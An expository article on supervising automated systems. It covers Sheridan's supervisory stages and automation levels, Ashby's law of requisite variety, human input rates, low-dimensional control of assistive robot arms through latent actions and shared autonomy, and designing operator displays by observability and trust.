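# Supervising Complex Automated Systems Through Simple Controls and Displays

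## What supervising an automated system involves

An airline crew practises supervisory control when it enters a target altitude and leaves the control surfaces and engines to the autopilot. In supervisory control, people set goals and limits for a machine, watch it work and intervene when needed, while the machine handles the details. People use much the same approach to run power plants, robots, partly automated cars and, more recently, AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by using software tools. All of these are automation as defined in the FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, because a device or system independently performs a function that a person used to perform.

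The altitude selector is an input, meaning anything through which a person can affect the machine, and it gives the crew one dimension to control. A dimension is one independently variable quantity of a machine's state, its actions or a person's input; a two-axis joystick has two. To follow the selected altitude, the autopilot has to vary the aircraft's pitch and thrust from moment to moment, and these depend on the positions of surfaces, valves and pumps that no crew could set by hand all at once. A display carries information from the machine to the person. The crew sees altitude, speed, attitude and a few short labels, but not the state of every valve.

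Some of those labels name modes, which are conditions of the machine that determine how it behaves and what a given input does. On a typical autopilot, turning the altitude selector during a climb changes the height at which the aircraft will level off, but if the autopilot is holding an altitude, turning the selector has no effect until the crew also commands a climb. A crew that has lost track of the mode may dial in a new altitude, wait, and find the aircraft still flying level. This is an automation surprise, in which automation does something its operator did not expect or fails to do something the operator expected.

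### The supervisor's five stages

The standard description of the supervisor's job comes from the engineer Thomas Sheridan. *Engineering Psychology and Human Performance* (Wickens, Hollands and colleagues, 2015) credits him and his co-author Verplank with proposing the concept in 1978. According to *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army review of air defence systems, the idea grew out of a problem in space flight. Signals to a distant spacecraft can take minutes or hours to arrive, so nobody on the ground can steer it in real time. Sheridan proposed splitting the control intelligence between the ground controllers and the craft.

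In his general scheme, the operator works with one computer, which accepts commands and helps with decisions. That computer passes instructions to another, which runs the physical process. The operator does not normally control the process directly but can step in, and there is a gradual transition between supervisory control and ordinary manual control.

Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into five stages, which *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) summarizes. In the *plan* stage, the supervisor works out what the process and the automation can do, then sets goals, constraints and a strategy. The crew, for example, decides that 35,000 feet is a sensible altitude given the aircraft's weight, the weather and the clearance from air traffic control. In the *teach* stage, the crew turns the plan into instructions by entering the altitude and selecting the climb.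 The crew then *monitors* whether the aircraft is doing what it should and *intervenes* if it is not, either by revising the instructions or by taking more direct control. Afterwards, the crew *learns* by reviewing what happened to improve the next plan.

The stages form loops, and Hawley and colleagues report three, one inside another. Monitoring leads to more monitoring, an intervention leads back to teaching, and learning leads back to planning. Park and colleagues draw only the last two, though the difference is probably only in the drawing. The loops run at very different speeds. On a flight deck, a crew may go round the monitoring loop every few seconds and the teaching loop several times in a flight, while the learning loop can take a career. Effort also shifts between loops, so a crew that gives a careless instruction has to do more monitoring and correction later.

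### Types and levels of automation

Sheridan also offered a ten-level scale of how much the computer does, which Hawley and colleagues reproduce. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one action, at level 5 it carries out that suggestion if the operator approves, and at level 6 it gives the operator a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then informs the operator, and at level 10 it does everything and ignores the operator. The step from 5 to 6 is a large one because a distracted operator who does nothing stops the action at level 5 but lets it through at level 6.

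A single number describes an autopilot badly, because designers automate some parts of a job heavily and others hardly at all. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore separated four functions, each of which a designer can automate to a different degree. In the climb to 35,000 feet they look like this:

- Information acquisition: sensors measure air pressure, speed and attitude.
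- Information analysis: a computer turns the readings into an altitude and a rate of climb, and works out when to begin levelling off.
- Decision and action selection: the crew picks the altitude, and the autopilot picks the pitch and thrust that will get there.
- Action implementation: actuators move the control surfaces and change the engine settings.

Three of the four are almost wholly automatic, and the crew keeps a share of the other, the decision. How large that share should be is a design question with no general answer. According to Hawley and colleagues, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens held that designers should weigh the automation's reliability, the consequences of its failures, and the effects on the operator's workload, awareness, trust and skill. They also held that keeping a person actively involved can be worth some loss of theoretical performance.

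### Why a few inputs can be enough

An aircraft in a climb meets gusts, shifting loads and uneven thrust, in combinations that the crew could not list in advance. Yet the crew can control the climb by dialling in one number. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby worked out the limits of such control, which he called the law of requisite variety. "Variety" means the number of distinct possibilities.

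Ashby described the problem as a game on a table, where each row is a disturbance and each column is a possible response. The regulator, which is whatever responds to the disturbance, selects a column once the row is known. The cell where they meet is the outcome. Ashby required that no outcome appear twice in the same column, so using the same response for two different disturbances always gives different outcomes. If the table has *r* rows and *c* columns, the regulator therefore cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below *r*/*c*.

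With 12 disturbances and 3 responses, at least 4 outcomes remain. The table below meets Ashby's condition, and the bold cells mark one optimal choice of response to each disturbance.

| Disturbance | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **a** | b | c |
| 2 | c | **a** | b |
| 3 | b | c | **a** |
| 4 | **d** | e | f |
| 5 | f | **d** | e |
| 6 | e | f | **d** |
| 7 | **g** | h | i |
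| 8 | i | **g** | h |
| 9 | h | i | **g** |
| 10 | **j** | k | l |
| 11 | l | **j** | k |
| 12 | k | l | **j** |

Each outcome occurs at most once per column, so with three columns it can cover at most three rows, and twelve rows need at least four outcomes. Measured in logarithms, the variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of the disturbances minus that of the responses. Here that is log₂ 12 − log₂ 3 = 2 bits, or four outcomes. This is a minimum, and a less convenient table would leave more than four.

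The floor depends heavily on the condition about columns. Many disturbances have no significant effect even if the regulator does not react, as when an aircraft's own stability damps a small gust. Ashby covered this case by letting each outcome occur *k* times in a column, which lowers the floor to *r*/(*kc*). In a table of 12 rows and 3 columns, if every outcome occurred four times per column, a single outcome could cover all twelve rows. Heylighen and Joslyn's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an encyclopedia entry on Principia Cybernetica Web, therefore rejects the popular version of the law, that a controller must always have at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. Their counterexample is a bacterium that can only raise or lower the rate of its random movements, yet finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment.

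Ashby resolved the puzzle of the single number by separating the controller, who chooses the target, from the regulator, which supplies the responses. A crew that had to meet the twelve disturbances itself with three buttons could at best reduce the outcomes to four. With an autopilot that has twelve responses, and a table in which every row contains every target the crew might want, the outcome can be held to whichever target the crew chooses. The variety the crew must supply then depends on the number of targets it wants to choose among, not the number of possible disturbances. If the selector offers 400 altitudes, one choice carries less than 9 bits of information.

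The theorem is about arrangements in a table and, as Ashby put it, "owes nothing to experiment", so no invention can get round it. But it takes the table as given, which leaves most practical questions open, such as which disturbances the designers foresaw and whether the target was wise. The regulator in the game always sees the disturbance before it responds, but a real autopilot with a blocked sensor may not. When the autopilot has no response to a disturbance, the crew must handle it, and the few inputs they have may not be enough.

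### How much a person can tell a machine

A person still has to convey the target, and people convey information slowly. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits per second, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. They count the different actions a person could take in a given time, ignoring variations that don't affect the task.

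An advanced typist, for example, produces 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second at five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. How hard the typist strikes the keys is not part of the calculation. Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that this rate means the typist could produce roughly 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second.

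Other activities in the paper's table range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to 30–50 for recognising objects, with speech across 17 languages at 39, so the figure of 10 bits per second is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. In the experiment reported in *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* (2026), people delivered between 4.8 and 6.4 bits per second with a mouse, near the lower end of that range, and under 0.5 with a brain–computer interface. An exercise in Ashby's book gives a figure for a ship similar to that for the mouse. An engine-room telegraph with nine speeds, used at most once every five seconds, and a wheel with fifty rudder positions each second can together carry about 6.3 bits per second. Ashby took it from experience that this is normally enough.

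The main dispute is about what the count leaves out. *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (Case Western Reserve University, 2025) reports that Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at the university, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but noted that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. Zheng and Meister answer one objection from unconscious processing by calculating that kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual wiring adapted to the stripes, had absorbed only about 2 bits about the orientations around them. That calculation concerns what a brain takes in from its surroundings and does not address the constant small corrections that keep a walker upright.

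The objection matters less for supervision than for neuroscience, because an altitude selector registers only the altitude the pilot chose, not how the pilot's muscles turned it. Even walking may be a form of supervision. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain–computer interfaces, points out that much of the complexity of behaviour can lie in the body, in lower-level neural control and in sensory feedback. On that view, a person decides where to go at a few bits per second, and the spinal cord and muscles regulate much of the movement.

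It is less clear whether people can take in much more information than they can give out. *Leverage Laws* (2026), a paper on working with AI agents, assumes that a person can convey at most about 20 bits per second to an agent, and argues that a good dashboard can send back orders of magnitude more than prose can. A screen can certainly carry more, but Zheng and Meister find that people use what they perceive at about the same rate as they act, even though roughly a billion bits per second reach their senses. If they are right, a richer dashboard helps mainly by putting the few bits that matter where the person will find them.

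### Where the arrangement can fail

Supervision can fail at the input, at the display and in the operator's expectations. At the input, a crew may enter the wrong altitude, which a good autopilot will then hold accurately. The crew may also make a mode error, which is an action that would be right in the mode the operator assumes but is wrong in the actual one. The selector turn that did nothing was a mode error.

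When an autopilot works well, the crew can find it harder to notice trouble. Ashby observed that a good regulator blocks information. For example, passengers with a good pilot have a smooth flight and cannot tell whether it is gusty outside. A crew supervising a good autopilot is partly in the same position. The aircraft can fly level while the autopilot uses up its last reserve of control to keep it level, and the crew has little reason to step in unless a display shows that effort. A display can also omit the autopilot's mode or a condition that is about to change it. Formal methods can check whether a display and a manual contain enough information to predict what the machine will do next.

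The operator has to interpret even a complete display, using a mental model, which is what the operator believes about how the machine works. A wrong model can cause mode confusion, in which the operator believes the machine is in one mode when it is in another. Hawley and colleagues group the problems of supervisory control under two headings, the decay of manual skill and the loss of situation awareness (knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next). Both problems make it harder for someone who has only been watching to take over, and they also make a wrong belief harder to correct. For example, a pilot who is sure that the climb has begun may attribute a steady altimeter reading to a slow response.

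## How a few inputs direct many moving parts

A flight crew can control a climb with one number because the autopilot works out how to reach the new altitude. A person eating dinner with a wheelchair-mounted robot arm needs more control over how the arm moves. The fork has to reach a piece of tofu at the right angle and then cut, stab or scoop it. Such an arm can have seven joints, while its user may have only a joystick with two or three axes, a sip-and-puff tube or a brain–computer interface.

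Designers have several ways to turn two joystick readings into seven joint speeds. They can pass the readings to lower-level controllers as targets, let the user switch what the joystick controls, fix combinations of joints in advance, or train a program to convert the readings into a full movement. Many systems combine these methods.

### Targets for lower-level controllers

A control loop measures a quantity, compares it with a target and acts to reduce the difference. In nested loops, the output of one loop becomes the target of the loop below it. For example, an autopilot can turn an altitude error into a target pitch, and a faster loop then moves the control surfaces until the aircraft reaches that pitch.

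The top-level target for a robot arm is usually the position and orientation of the gripper. The robot in *RynnWorld-Latent* (2026) has two seven-joint arms and two 20-joint hands, 54 dimensions in all. Trackers on the operator's body measure where each wrist is relative to the chest, 100–120 times a second. A solver then works out joint commands that would put the robot's wrists in the same place (inverse kinematics), so the operator doesn't have to think about the angles of the arm joints. A trajectory generator limits the speed, acceleration and jerk of the motion, and the arms receive the final commands 200 times a second.

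That operator can still supply many dimensions of input at once by moving both arms and wearing sensor gloves, which many disabled users cannot do. In *Beyond Cybathlon* (2026), the user commands a legged robot by moving a two-axis joystick with the lips. In one mode, the user steers the robot from place to place while a walking program moves the legs. The paper therefore counts only three dimensions for the base, plus six for the arm.

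What an input sets, such as a speed or an angle, also matters. In *Point and Go* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), people used a joystick to aim a laser pointer held by a robot arm. Aiming took 5.9 seconds on average when the joystick set the speed of rotation, and 4.5 seconds when it set an angle that a feedback loop then held. When the joystick sets an angle, releasing it returns the gripper to where it started, so mistakes are easy to undo.

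Nested loops spare the user from controlling each joint, but the gripper still moves in six dimensions, three of position and three of orientation. A two-axis joystick can control only two of them at a time.

### What two axes cannot reach at one moment

Suppose the mapping from joystick to arm is a fixed table of numbers *B*, with seven rows and two columns, so that the joint speeds are *a* = *Bu* for a joystick reading *u*. Every movement the user can command is then a weighted sum of the two columns of *B*. These movements form a plane within a seven-dimensional space, and the user cannot command movement in the other five dimensions.

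If the two axes control the gripper's horizontal movement, the fork can slide in any direction over the plate but cannot descend, tilt or turn. A sawing cut is impossible in that mode because the fork would have to slide and descend at the same time. A nonlinear mapping can bend the plane into a curved surface, but the surface still has only two dimensions.

A movement that the controls can't produce directly may still be possible through a series of other movements. A car can't slide sideways into a parking space, but a driver with only steering and speed can get it there by going back and forth. People controlling a robotic arm can do something similar if the mapping from their inputs to the arm's movements changes along the way, either because they change it or because it depends on where the arm is.

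### Switching modes

Changing the mapping by hand is the standard method for assistive arms. Each mode assigns the joystick's directions to a different pair of movements. A common set has three modes: horizontal movement (*x*–*y*), height and turning (*z*–yaw), and the two kinds of tilt (roll–pitch). Together they cover all six dimensions of the gripper's movement.

Losey, Jeon and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Latent Actions to Control Assistive Robots*, work through what this requires of someone cutting tofu, and contrast it with a mapping learned from demonstrations:

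| Step | With three modes | With the learned mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Bring the fork over the tofu | *x*–*y* mode | Push up or down to reach |
| Turn the fork for cutting | Switch to roll–pitch | Push left or right to cut |
| Cut | Switch to *z*–yaw | Continue left or right |
| Turn the fork upright | Switch back to roll–pitch | Included in the motion |
| Stab the piece | Switch back to *z*–yaw | Push up or down to stab |

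The modes require four switches even if the user never makes a correction. The learned mapping requires none.

Some of that burden comes from a poor choice of modes. Wang and colleagues redesigned the modes of a seven-joint arm controlled by a three-axis joystick so that one axis points the gripper and another moves it in the direction it is pointing. Eleven non-disabled people used the arm to move a banana, pour cereal and open a cabinet. They averaged 76.8 seconds and 7.4 mode switches per trial with the new modes, compared with 111.9 seconds and 11.1 switches with the conventional ones.

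The same experiment included a learned mapping with no modes, which was the slowest at 126.8 seconds. Most of the extra time came from the cabinet door, where it took 123 seconds longer than the new modes. On the banana task, the two did not differ significantly. The result does not rule out learned control, because this mapping was linear at each arm position, unlike the one in the tofu example. It does show that the conventional modes are fairly easy to beat.

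Software can also switch the joystick mapping. In *LAMS* (2025), a large language model picks the mapping from a description of the current situation, and each correction by the user becomes an example for later choices. This saves the user effort, but a switch the user did not make can lead to a mode error.

### Fixed combinations of joints

People rarely move one joint at a time. When a hand closes on a cup, the fingers bend together, so a single number can describe much of the movement. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds such patterns in recorded data. The first component is the combination of joint movements along which the recordings vary most, and each later component is the one along which they vary most at right angles to all the earlier ones. A two-axis joystick can then control an arm through the first two components. The arm's action is *a* = *z*₁*e*₁ + *z*₂*e*₂, where *e*₁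 and *e*₂ are the components and *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the joystick readings.

Each component has an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the variation it accounts for. If the seven eigenvalues for an arm were 6, 2.5, 1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.06 and 0.04, two components would keep 85% of the variation and three would keep 95%. *EigenDEXplore* (2026) chooses the number of components for robot hands this way, and the number depends on both the hand and the dataset. But small movements can matter too. The final tilt that lets a fork cut may account for very little of the variation in the arm's movement during a meal, and so fall outside the first two components.

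Recent work on hands uses these components mainly to help machine learning. In *Task-oriented grasping for dexterous robots using postural synergies and reinforcement learning* (2026), a program that learned to grasp in the space of principal components earned higher final rewards than programs that controlled every joint or used a nonlinear compression. This is good evidence that a few dimensions describe grasping well, but no person controlled the hand.

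For a person steering an arm, the main weakness of PCA is that its combinations stay the same wherever the arm is. *Controlling Assistive Robots with Learned Latent Actions* (Losey, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a simulated five-joint arm that had to follow a wave-shaped path using one input. Holding the input to the right should raise the gripper on one part of the wave and lower it on another, which no fixed combination can do. A nonlinear mapping that ignored the arm's position was hardly better, with 98% of PCA's error in reproducing the demonstrated actions. When the mapping accounted for the arm's position, the error fell to 1.4% of PCA's. PCA still gave the most regular response to the input, so the more accurate mapping was a little less predictable.

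### Learned latent actions

A latent action is a low-dimensional command that a learned program expands into a full machine action. In the notation of Losey, Jeon and colleagues, the expansion is

a_h = φ(z, c)

where:

- z is the latent action, which for a two-axis joystick is a pair of numbers;
- c is the context, meaning the information available to the program, such as the arm's joint positions and the location of the food;
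- φ is the decoder, a function learned from demonstrations;
- a_h is the resulting action, here seven joint speeds, with *h* for the human who commanded it.

To train the decoder, someone guides the arm by hand through reaching, cutting and scooping while the robot records its context and actions. An encoder then compresses each action into two numbers, and the decoder tries to rebuild the action from those numbers and the context. Training reduces the difference between the original and the rebuilt action. In the variational version, it also penalizes irregular arrangements of the latent actions, so that a slight push on the joystick is less likely to cause a large movement. When a person operates the robot, the joystick supplies the two numbers instead of the encoder.

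Losey and colleagues set out four properties that a usable mapping needs. Below, T(s, a) is the state that results when the robot takes action *a* in state *s*, and the context is only the state.

- **Conditioning.** The same input must be able to do different things in different places, so the decoder has to be φ(z, c) and not φ(z).
- **Controllability.** For every pair of states s_i and s_j in the demonstrations, some sequence of latent actions must lead from the first to the second. Starting at s_0 = s_i and applying s_k = T(s_{k−1}, φ(z_k, s_{k−1})), the robot must be able to reach s_K = s_j.
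- **Consistency.** The same input should have similar effects in nearby states. If ‖s_1 − s_2‖ < δ, then d_M(T(s_1, φ(z, s_1)), T(s_2, φ(z, s_2))) < ε, where d_M measures whatever matters in the task, such as the angle of a cup.
- **Scalability.** Larger inputs should cause larger movements. Formally, ‖s − s′‖ → ∞ as ‖z‖ → ∞, where s′ = T(s, φ(z, s)).

The last two tests are weak because consistency excludes very little unless ε is small, and a limit at infinity doesn't constrain the small pushes that people make. In their simulations, the researchers therefore used a more practical measure, which was how closely movement followed a straight-line relation to the input. Controllability covers only states that appear in the demonstrations.

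The program also has to know the context. In *Learning Visually Guided Latent Actions for Assistive Teleoperation* (2021), Karamcheti, Zhai and colleagues obtained it from a camera, using an object detector that needed only 75–100 labelled images. People could then use a single control axis to make a seven-joint arm push various objects around a table, and they succeeded significantly more often than with the other control methods in the study.

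### Sharing control with the robot

A small error in a latent action can move the whole arm off course. Shared autonomy reduces such errors by combining the user's command with one that the robot generates itself. The usual blend is

a = (1 − α)a_h + αa_r

where a_r is the robot's own action and α, between 0 and 1, is the robot's share of the control. At α = 0 the user has full control, and at α = 1 the joystick no longer moves the arm directly.

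To choose a_r, Losey and colleagues' program assigns a probability b(g) to each goal g that the user might have, such as each item of food on the table. It then moves toward all the goals at once, weighting each by its probability: a_r = Σ b(g)(g − s). After each joystick input, it raises the probability of the goals that would make that input likely.

Suppose that two cups stand 10 cm to the left and right of the gripper, and the program puts the probability of the left cup at 0.9. Counting leftward speeds as negative, the robot's action is 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 10 = −8 cm per second. If the user does want the left cup but has an unsteady hand, a share of α = 0.5 halves every unwanted movement and the robot supplies a steady pull in the right direction. If the user wants the right cup and pushes that way at 4 cm per second, the result depends on α:

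| α | User's part | Robot's part | Movement (cm/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 to the right |
| 0.25 | 3 | −2 | 1 to the right |
| 0.33 | 2.7 | −2.7 | none |
| 0.5 | 2 | −4 | 2 to the left |
| 1 | 0 | −8 | 8 to the left |

Above one third, the arm moves against the user's command. The user can correct this by continuing to push right, because each push makes the right cup more probable, which eventually reverses the assistance.

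With latent actions, a user can lose the ability to switch goals. The decoder's context now includes the goal probabilities, so moving the joystick left or right chooses between the two cups at first. Once one cup is very likely to be the goal, the same movements control how the gripper grasps it. If the user then changes their mind, there may be no joystick position that leads to the other cup. Simulated users of Losey and colleagues' system got stuck in this way. The researchers then rewarded the decoder during training for keeping at least one latent action for each goal that led towards it, after which the simulated users could switch.

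People also seem to dislike giving up too much control. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), 24 participants controlled a seven-joint arm with a joystick and set the amount of assistance with a dial. More goal-directed autonomy made them feel less in control. More assistance does not always improve performance either. In HARMONIC, an earlier dataset of 24 people spearing marshmallows with a robot arm, assistance worked best when it had twice the weight of the user's command (α = 2/3), and full assistance did worse.

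Newer systems replace the fixed blend. *Learning Multimodal AI Algorithms for Amplifying Limited User Input* (2025) describes ARAS, a program that uses an overhead camera to help expand limited commands into seven-joint motion. The paper compares ARAS with fully manual and fully autonomous control in a study of 23 healthy participants. According to *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), success rose from 86% with manual control to 92.8% with ARAS.

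*Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and spoken instructions into robot arm movements. Such models often reach the right object but grasp it badly. In Assistron, the model does the reaching, and the system prompts the user for joystick input when the gripper is about to grasp or release something. The user can also step in at any time.

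Assistron also avoids simple averaging, which would send the arm into a glass if the user steered left around it and the robot steered right. Instead, it treats the joystick reading as an imprecise measurement of the action the user intends, and looks for an action that fits the reading and is plausible according to the model. The assumed imprecision plays the same role as α, with a smaller value keeping the arm closer to the joystick command. Song and colleagues report that people using Assistron to rearrange objects on a table succeeded more often than the model did alone, and with less effort than with the joystick alone.

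### Tests with users

Losey and colleagues ran four studies of latent actions with non-disabled people, all using a seven-joint arm. In the first, ten people steered a fork to one of three marshmallows and succeeded in 44 of 50 trials. They needed less time, joystick input and arm movement than the HARMONIC participants did with the best level of assistance. But those participants were different people tested earlier, so some of the gap may not be due to the controls.

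In the second study, eleven participants each used both methods to make a mock apple pie, pouring ingredients from containers, putting an apple in a bowl and stirring. They used one joystick with latent actions, and two joysticks with conventional control, plus a button to switch between moving and turning the gripper. After less than seven minutes of demonstrations, latent actions were faster, took less input and felt easier, but participants showed no clear preference.

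The third study added assistance through shared autonomy. Ten students cut tofu and dipped a marshmallow in icing and rice, using both conventional control and latent actions, each with and without assistance. Assistance kept the fork closer to the goals under either control method, and latent actions with assistance gave the shortest total time. In the marshmallow task, people using conventional control with assistance kept the fork in its stabbing position throughout, even when they needed to scoop. Assistance apparently got them to the right plate, but they still found turning the fork too much trouble.

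Everyone in the earlier studies had used the same joystick directions. In the fourth study, ten people watched sample movements and chose the joystick direction they would expect to produce each one. A second learned function, z = f(u, c), then converted their joystick readings *u* into latent actions *z*. There were few answers to train on, so the training also relied on the assumptions that larger pushes should cause larger movements, that opposite pushes should cancel, and that nearby positions should behave alike. Participants finished faster and undid fewer movements than with unadjusted controls. When the function was trained on the answers alone, some participants could not complete a task because no joystick direction produced the movement they wanted.

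Two disabled men aged 28 and 42, with three and two years' experience of assistive arms, tried the system from home. They used an on-screen joystick and watched the robot through two cameras. Each man took over five minutes to do a dessert task with controls like his usual ones, and under two minutes with latent actions and assistance. Both preferred the new system, though one was unsure of the joystick directions for the first minute or two.

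Results from two people cannot show how well this would work for disabled users in general, and the video link may have made the conventional controls harder to use than usual. In all five studies, the tasks closely resembled the demonstrations. The results are therefore strong evidence that a learned mapping can make a familiar task easier, but much weaker evidence that it would help with varied tasks over a whole day.

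### Estimating when the mapping is unsure

One joystick movement can fit several intentions. If half the demonstrations show a cup being picked up by its lip and half by its handle, "forward" could mean either, but the decoder will still output a single action. *Conformalized Teleoperation* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) introduces a way to detect this ambiguity.

The network is trained to predict the action along with a lower and an upper bound for each joint speed, which should contain the user's intended action 90% of the time. These bounds are often too narrow for a new user. The method therefore takes examples in which the intended action is known and calculates how much wider each interval needed to be to include it. It then widens later intervals by a factor large enough to have covered about 90% of the examples so far.

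The method also adjusts its allowed error rate, which starts at 10%. With the paper's settings, each miss lowers this rate by 0.45 percentage points, which widens the next intervals, and each success raises it by 0.05 points. Nine successes balance one miss, so in the long run the method misses about one time in ten. If the bounds are far apart, it marks the input as uncertain, and the robot could then stop or ask for help.

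In the cup example, the original intervals contained the intended action 52.7% of the time and the adjusted ones 92.6%. For a simulated user who took strange, indirect routes to an object, the figures were 68.8% and 90.2%. The original intervals did worst with people whose joystick use differed from the training data. When three volunteers labelled recorded movements with the joystick input they would have given, the original intervals contained the intended action less than 10% of the time. Adjustment raised this considerably, but not to 90%.

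The method's guarantee explains the shortfall. It limits the gap between the actual and target miss rates to about 181 divided by the number of steps. One recording had only 35 steps, which puts the limit above 100 percentage points, so the guarantee rules nothing out. The limit falls to ten percentage points after about 1,800 steps.

The warnings marked inputs where predictions were less accurate. When the arm reached for an object, the average prediction error was 0.014 at marked inputs and 0.006 elsewhere. But the tests used recorded movements, so they do not show whether warnings would help someone steering a live robot. To adjust, the method also needs a record of what the user intended, which a robot in a kitchen usually lacks. Nor does the method distinguish between sources of uncertainty. An ambiguous command and an imprecise demonstration both produce wide intervals, but asking "lip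 or handle?" would help only with the first.

### Movements missing from the demonstrations

The joystick can't produce a movement that the decoder never learned, even if the arm is physically capable of it. For example, if the decoder learned only stabbing and scooping, a user who wants to twist spaghetti around the fork may find that every joystick direction produces something like a stab or a scoop.

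Losey and colleagues' solution is to keep the conventional modes available. The user twists the spaghetti with these slower modes, the robot records the movement, and later training adds it to the latent actions. The researchers don't resolve how to tell when the robot has enough new data or how to keep new movements from interfering with old ones. Such interference affects the user directly, because retraining can change what a familiar push on the joystick does.

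## What the display must show

Someone steering a fork over a plate can usually see the fork, but the operator of a power station, or of a drone that has flown out of sight, sees only what the display shows. The display's designer has to decide which of the machine's variables to include and how to draw them. A display can fail by leaving out a variable the operator needs or by showing it among too many numbers to read in time.

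### The display as a set of measurements

Designers can settle part of the choice of variables by calculation. Vinod, Summers and Oishi, in *User-interface design for MIMO LTI human-automation systems through sensor placement*, write the machine's state as a list of numbers *x* that changes according to

ẋ = Ax + Bu

where ẋ is the rate of change of the state, *u* is the control input, and *A* and *B* are fixed tables of numbers that describe how the machine works. The display is the output

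y = Cx

Each row of *C* is one quantity on the display, such as a speed or a temperature. The designer picks the rows from a list of candidates, subject to three requirements in order of importance:

1. The operator must be able to reconstruct the variables that the task depends on, and to predict them, which here means working out how fast they are changing.
2. The display must suit the operator's trust in the automation. An operator who trusts it less needs to follow more of the state.
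3. The display should contain as few quantities as possible.

An operator can often work out a quantity that isn't on the display. For example, an operator can judge speed by watching a displayed position change. The method therefore counts how many independent quantities there are among the displayed quantities and their successive rates of change. If adding the task's variables to the display doesn't increase that number, the operator could already work them out.

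*Trust-based user-interface design for human-automation systems* (Vinod, Thorpe and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the test with a robot that moves along a line, carries a camera and must stay above a minimum speed. The robot's state has four variables.

| On the display | What the operator can work out | Enough to check the speed? |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Position, speed, acceleration | Yes |
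| Speed | Speed, acceleration | Yes |
| Acceleration | Acceleration | No |
| Camera heading | Camera heading | No |
| Position and camera heading | All four | Yes |

Acceleration fails because a robot cruising at 1 metre per second and another cruising at 10 both have an acceleration of zero.

### Four drones

The main example in the earlier paper is a fleet of four identical drones that move along a horizontal line. Each drone has a position and a speed, so the fleet has eight state variables. The operator controls the leader, drone 1. Drones 2 and 3 follow the leader, and drone 4 follows drone 3.

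Let *p* be a drone's position, measured from its assigned place in the formation, and *v* its speed. Each follower accelerates in proportion to how far it has fallen behind the drone ahead and how much slower it is moving. For drone 3 the rule is

a₃ = (p₁ − p₃) + 4(v₁ − v₃)

and the other followers use the same rule with their own leaders.

The operator must either bring the leader to a waypoint or make it follow a planned path at a planned speed. Vinod and colleagues assume that the operator trusts the automation in normal operation, so the display should show as little of the state as the task allows. For both tasks, it needs to show only the leader's position, which gives *C* = [1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0]. The operator can infer the leader's speed from how its position changes, and the automation handles the other three drones. Showing only the leader's speed would reveal even less of the state,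 but the operator could not tell whether the leader had reached the waypoint.

Operation becomes abnormal when, for instance, the fleet flies close to a restricted area and sets off a protective program that the operator doesn't know. The operator may now distrust the automation, so the method looks for the smallest display from which all eight variables can be reconstructed. It selects the positions of drones 2 and 4. The leader is no longer on the display at all, and the operator has to work backwards to it:

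- The movement of drone 2 gives its position, speed and acceleration. Through the follower rule, these give the sum p₁ + 4v₁ for the leader.
- The rate at which drone 2's acceleration is changing then gives v₁, and so p₁, provided the operator knows what acceleration the leader has been commanded to make.
- The movement of drone 4 gives its own position, speed and acceleration, and so p₃ + 4v₃ for drone 3.
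- The rate at which drone 4's acceleration is changing supplies a second equation in p₃ and v₃, which is enough to find both.

The method picks drones 2 and 4 because they are at the ends of the two chains. A follower's movement depends on the drones ahead of it, but the leader's depends on no other drone and so gives no information about the rest. The command to the leader is also needed, because without it the two positions determine only the sum p₁ + 4v₁, not the leader's position and speed separately.

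Noisy measurements change both answers. The aim is then to make the reconstructed state as certain as possible, assuming the operator combines the readings as well as a statistically optimal estimator would.

| | Exact measurements | Noisy measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Leader's position | Leader's position and speed |
| Abnormal operation | Positions of drones 2 and 4 | Speeds of drones 2 and 4 |

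The first change makes sense. If two position readings taken a second apart can each be wrong by 1 metre, the speed calculated from them can be wrong by 2 metres per second, so it helps to measure speed directly. Showing speeds during abnormal operation helps in a similar way, because the operator then has one fewer rate of change to estimate.

But speeds alone can't show where the fleet is. If all four drones were 100 metres further along the line, the display would show the same speeds. The operator would also need at least one drone's position, especially if the trouble began near a restricted area.

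### From four drones to a power grid

The hard part of the method is searching the possible displays, because their number doubles with each candidate quantity. Eight candidates make 256 displays, and 54 make about 18 quadrillion. In their 2020 paper, Vinod and colleagues shortened the search by using the fact that adding a quantity to a display never reduces what the operator can reconstruct, and helps less the more the display already contains. A program can therefore add the most useful quantity at each step, and the resulting display will be within a known factor of the smallest one's size.

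The paper applies this to a standard model of a power grid with 118 junctions (buses) and 54 generators. Each generator has a phase and a rate of change of phase, so the model has 108 state variables. The operator must keep power flowing to one substation, and the variables considered for the display are the 54 phases. The paper also measures trust on a scale instead of treating it as a choice between trust and distrust. The lower the trust, the more dimensions of the state the operator must be able to reconstruct.

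| Trust in the automation | Dimensions required by the trust level | Phases on the display |
|---|---|---|
| High | 24 | 17 |
| Moderate | 44 | 22 |
| None | 108 | 54 |

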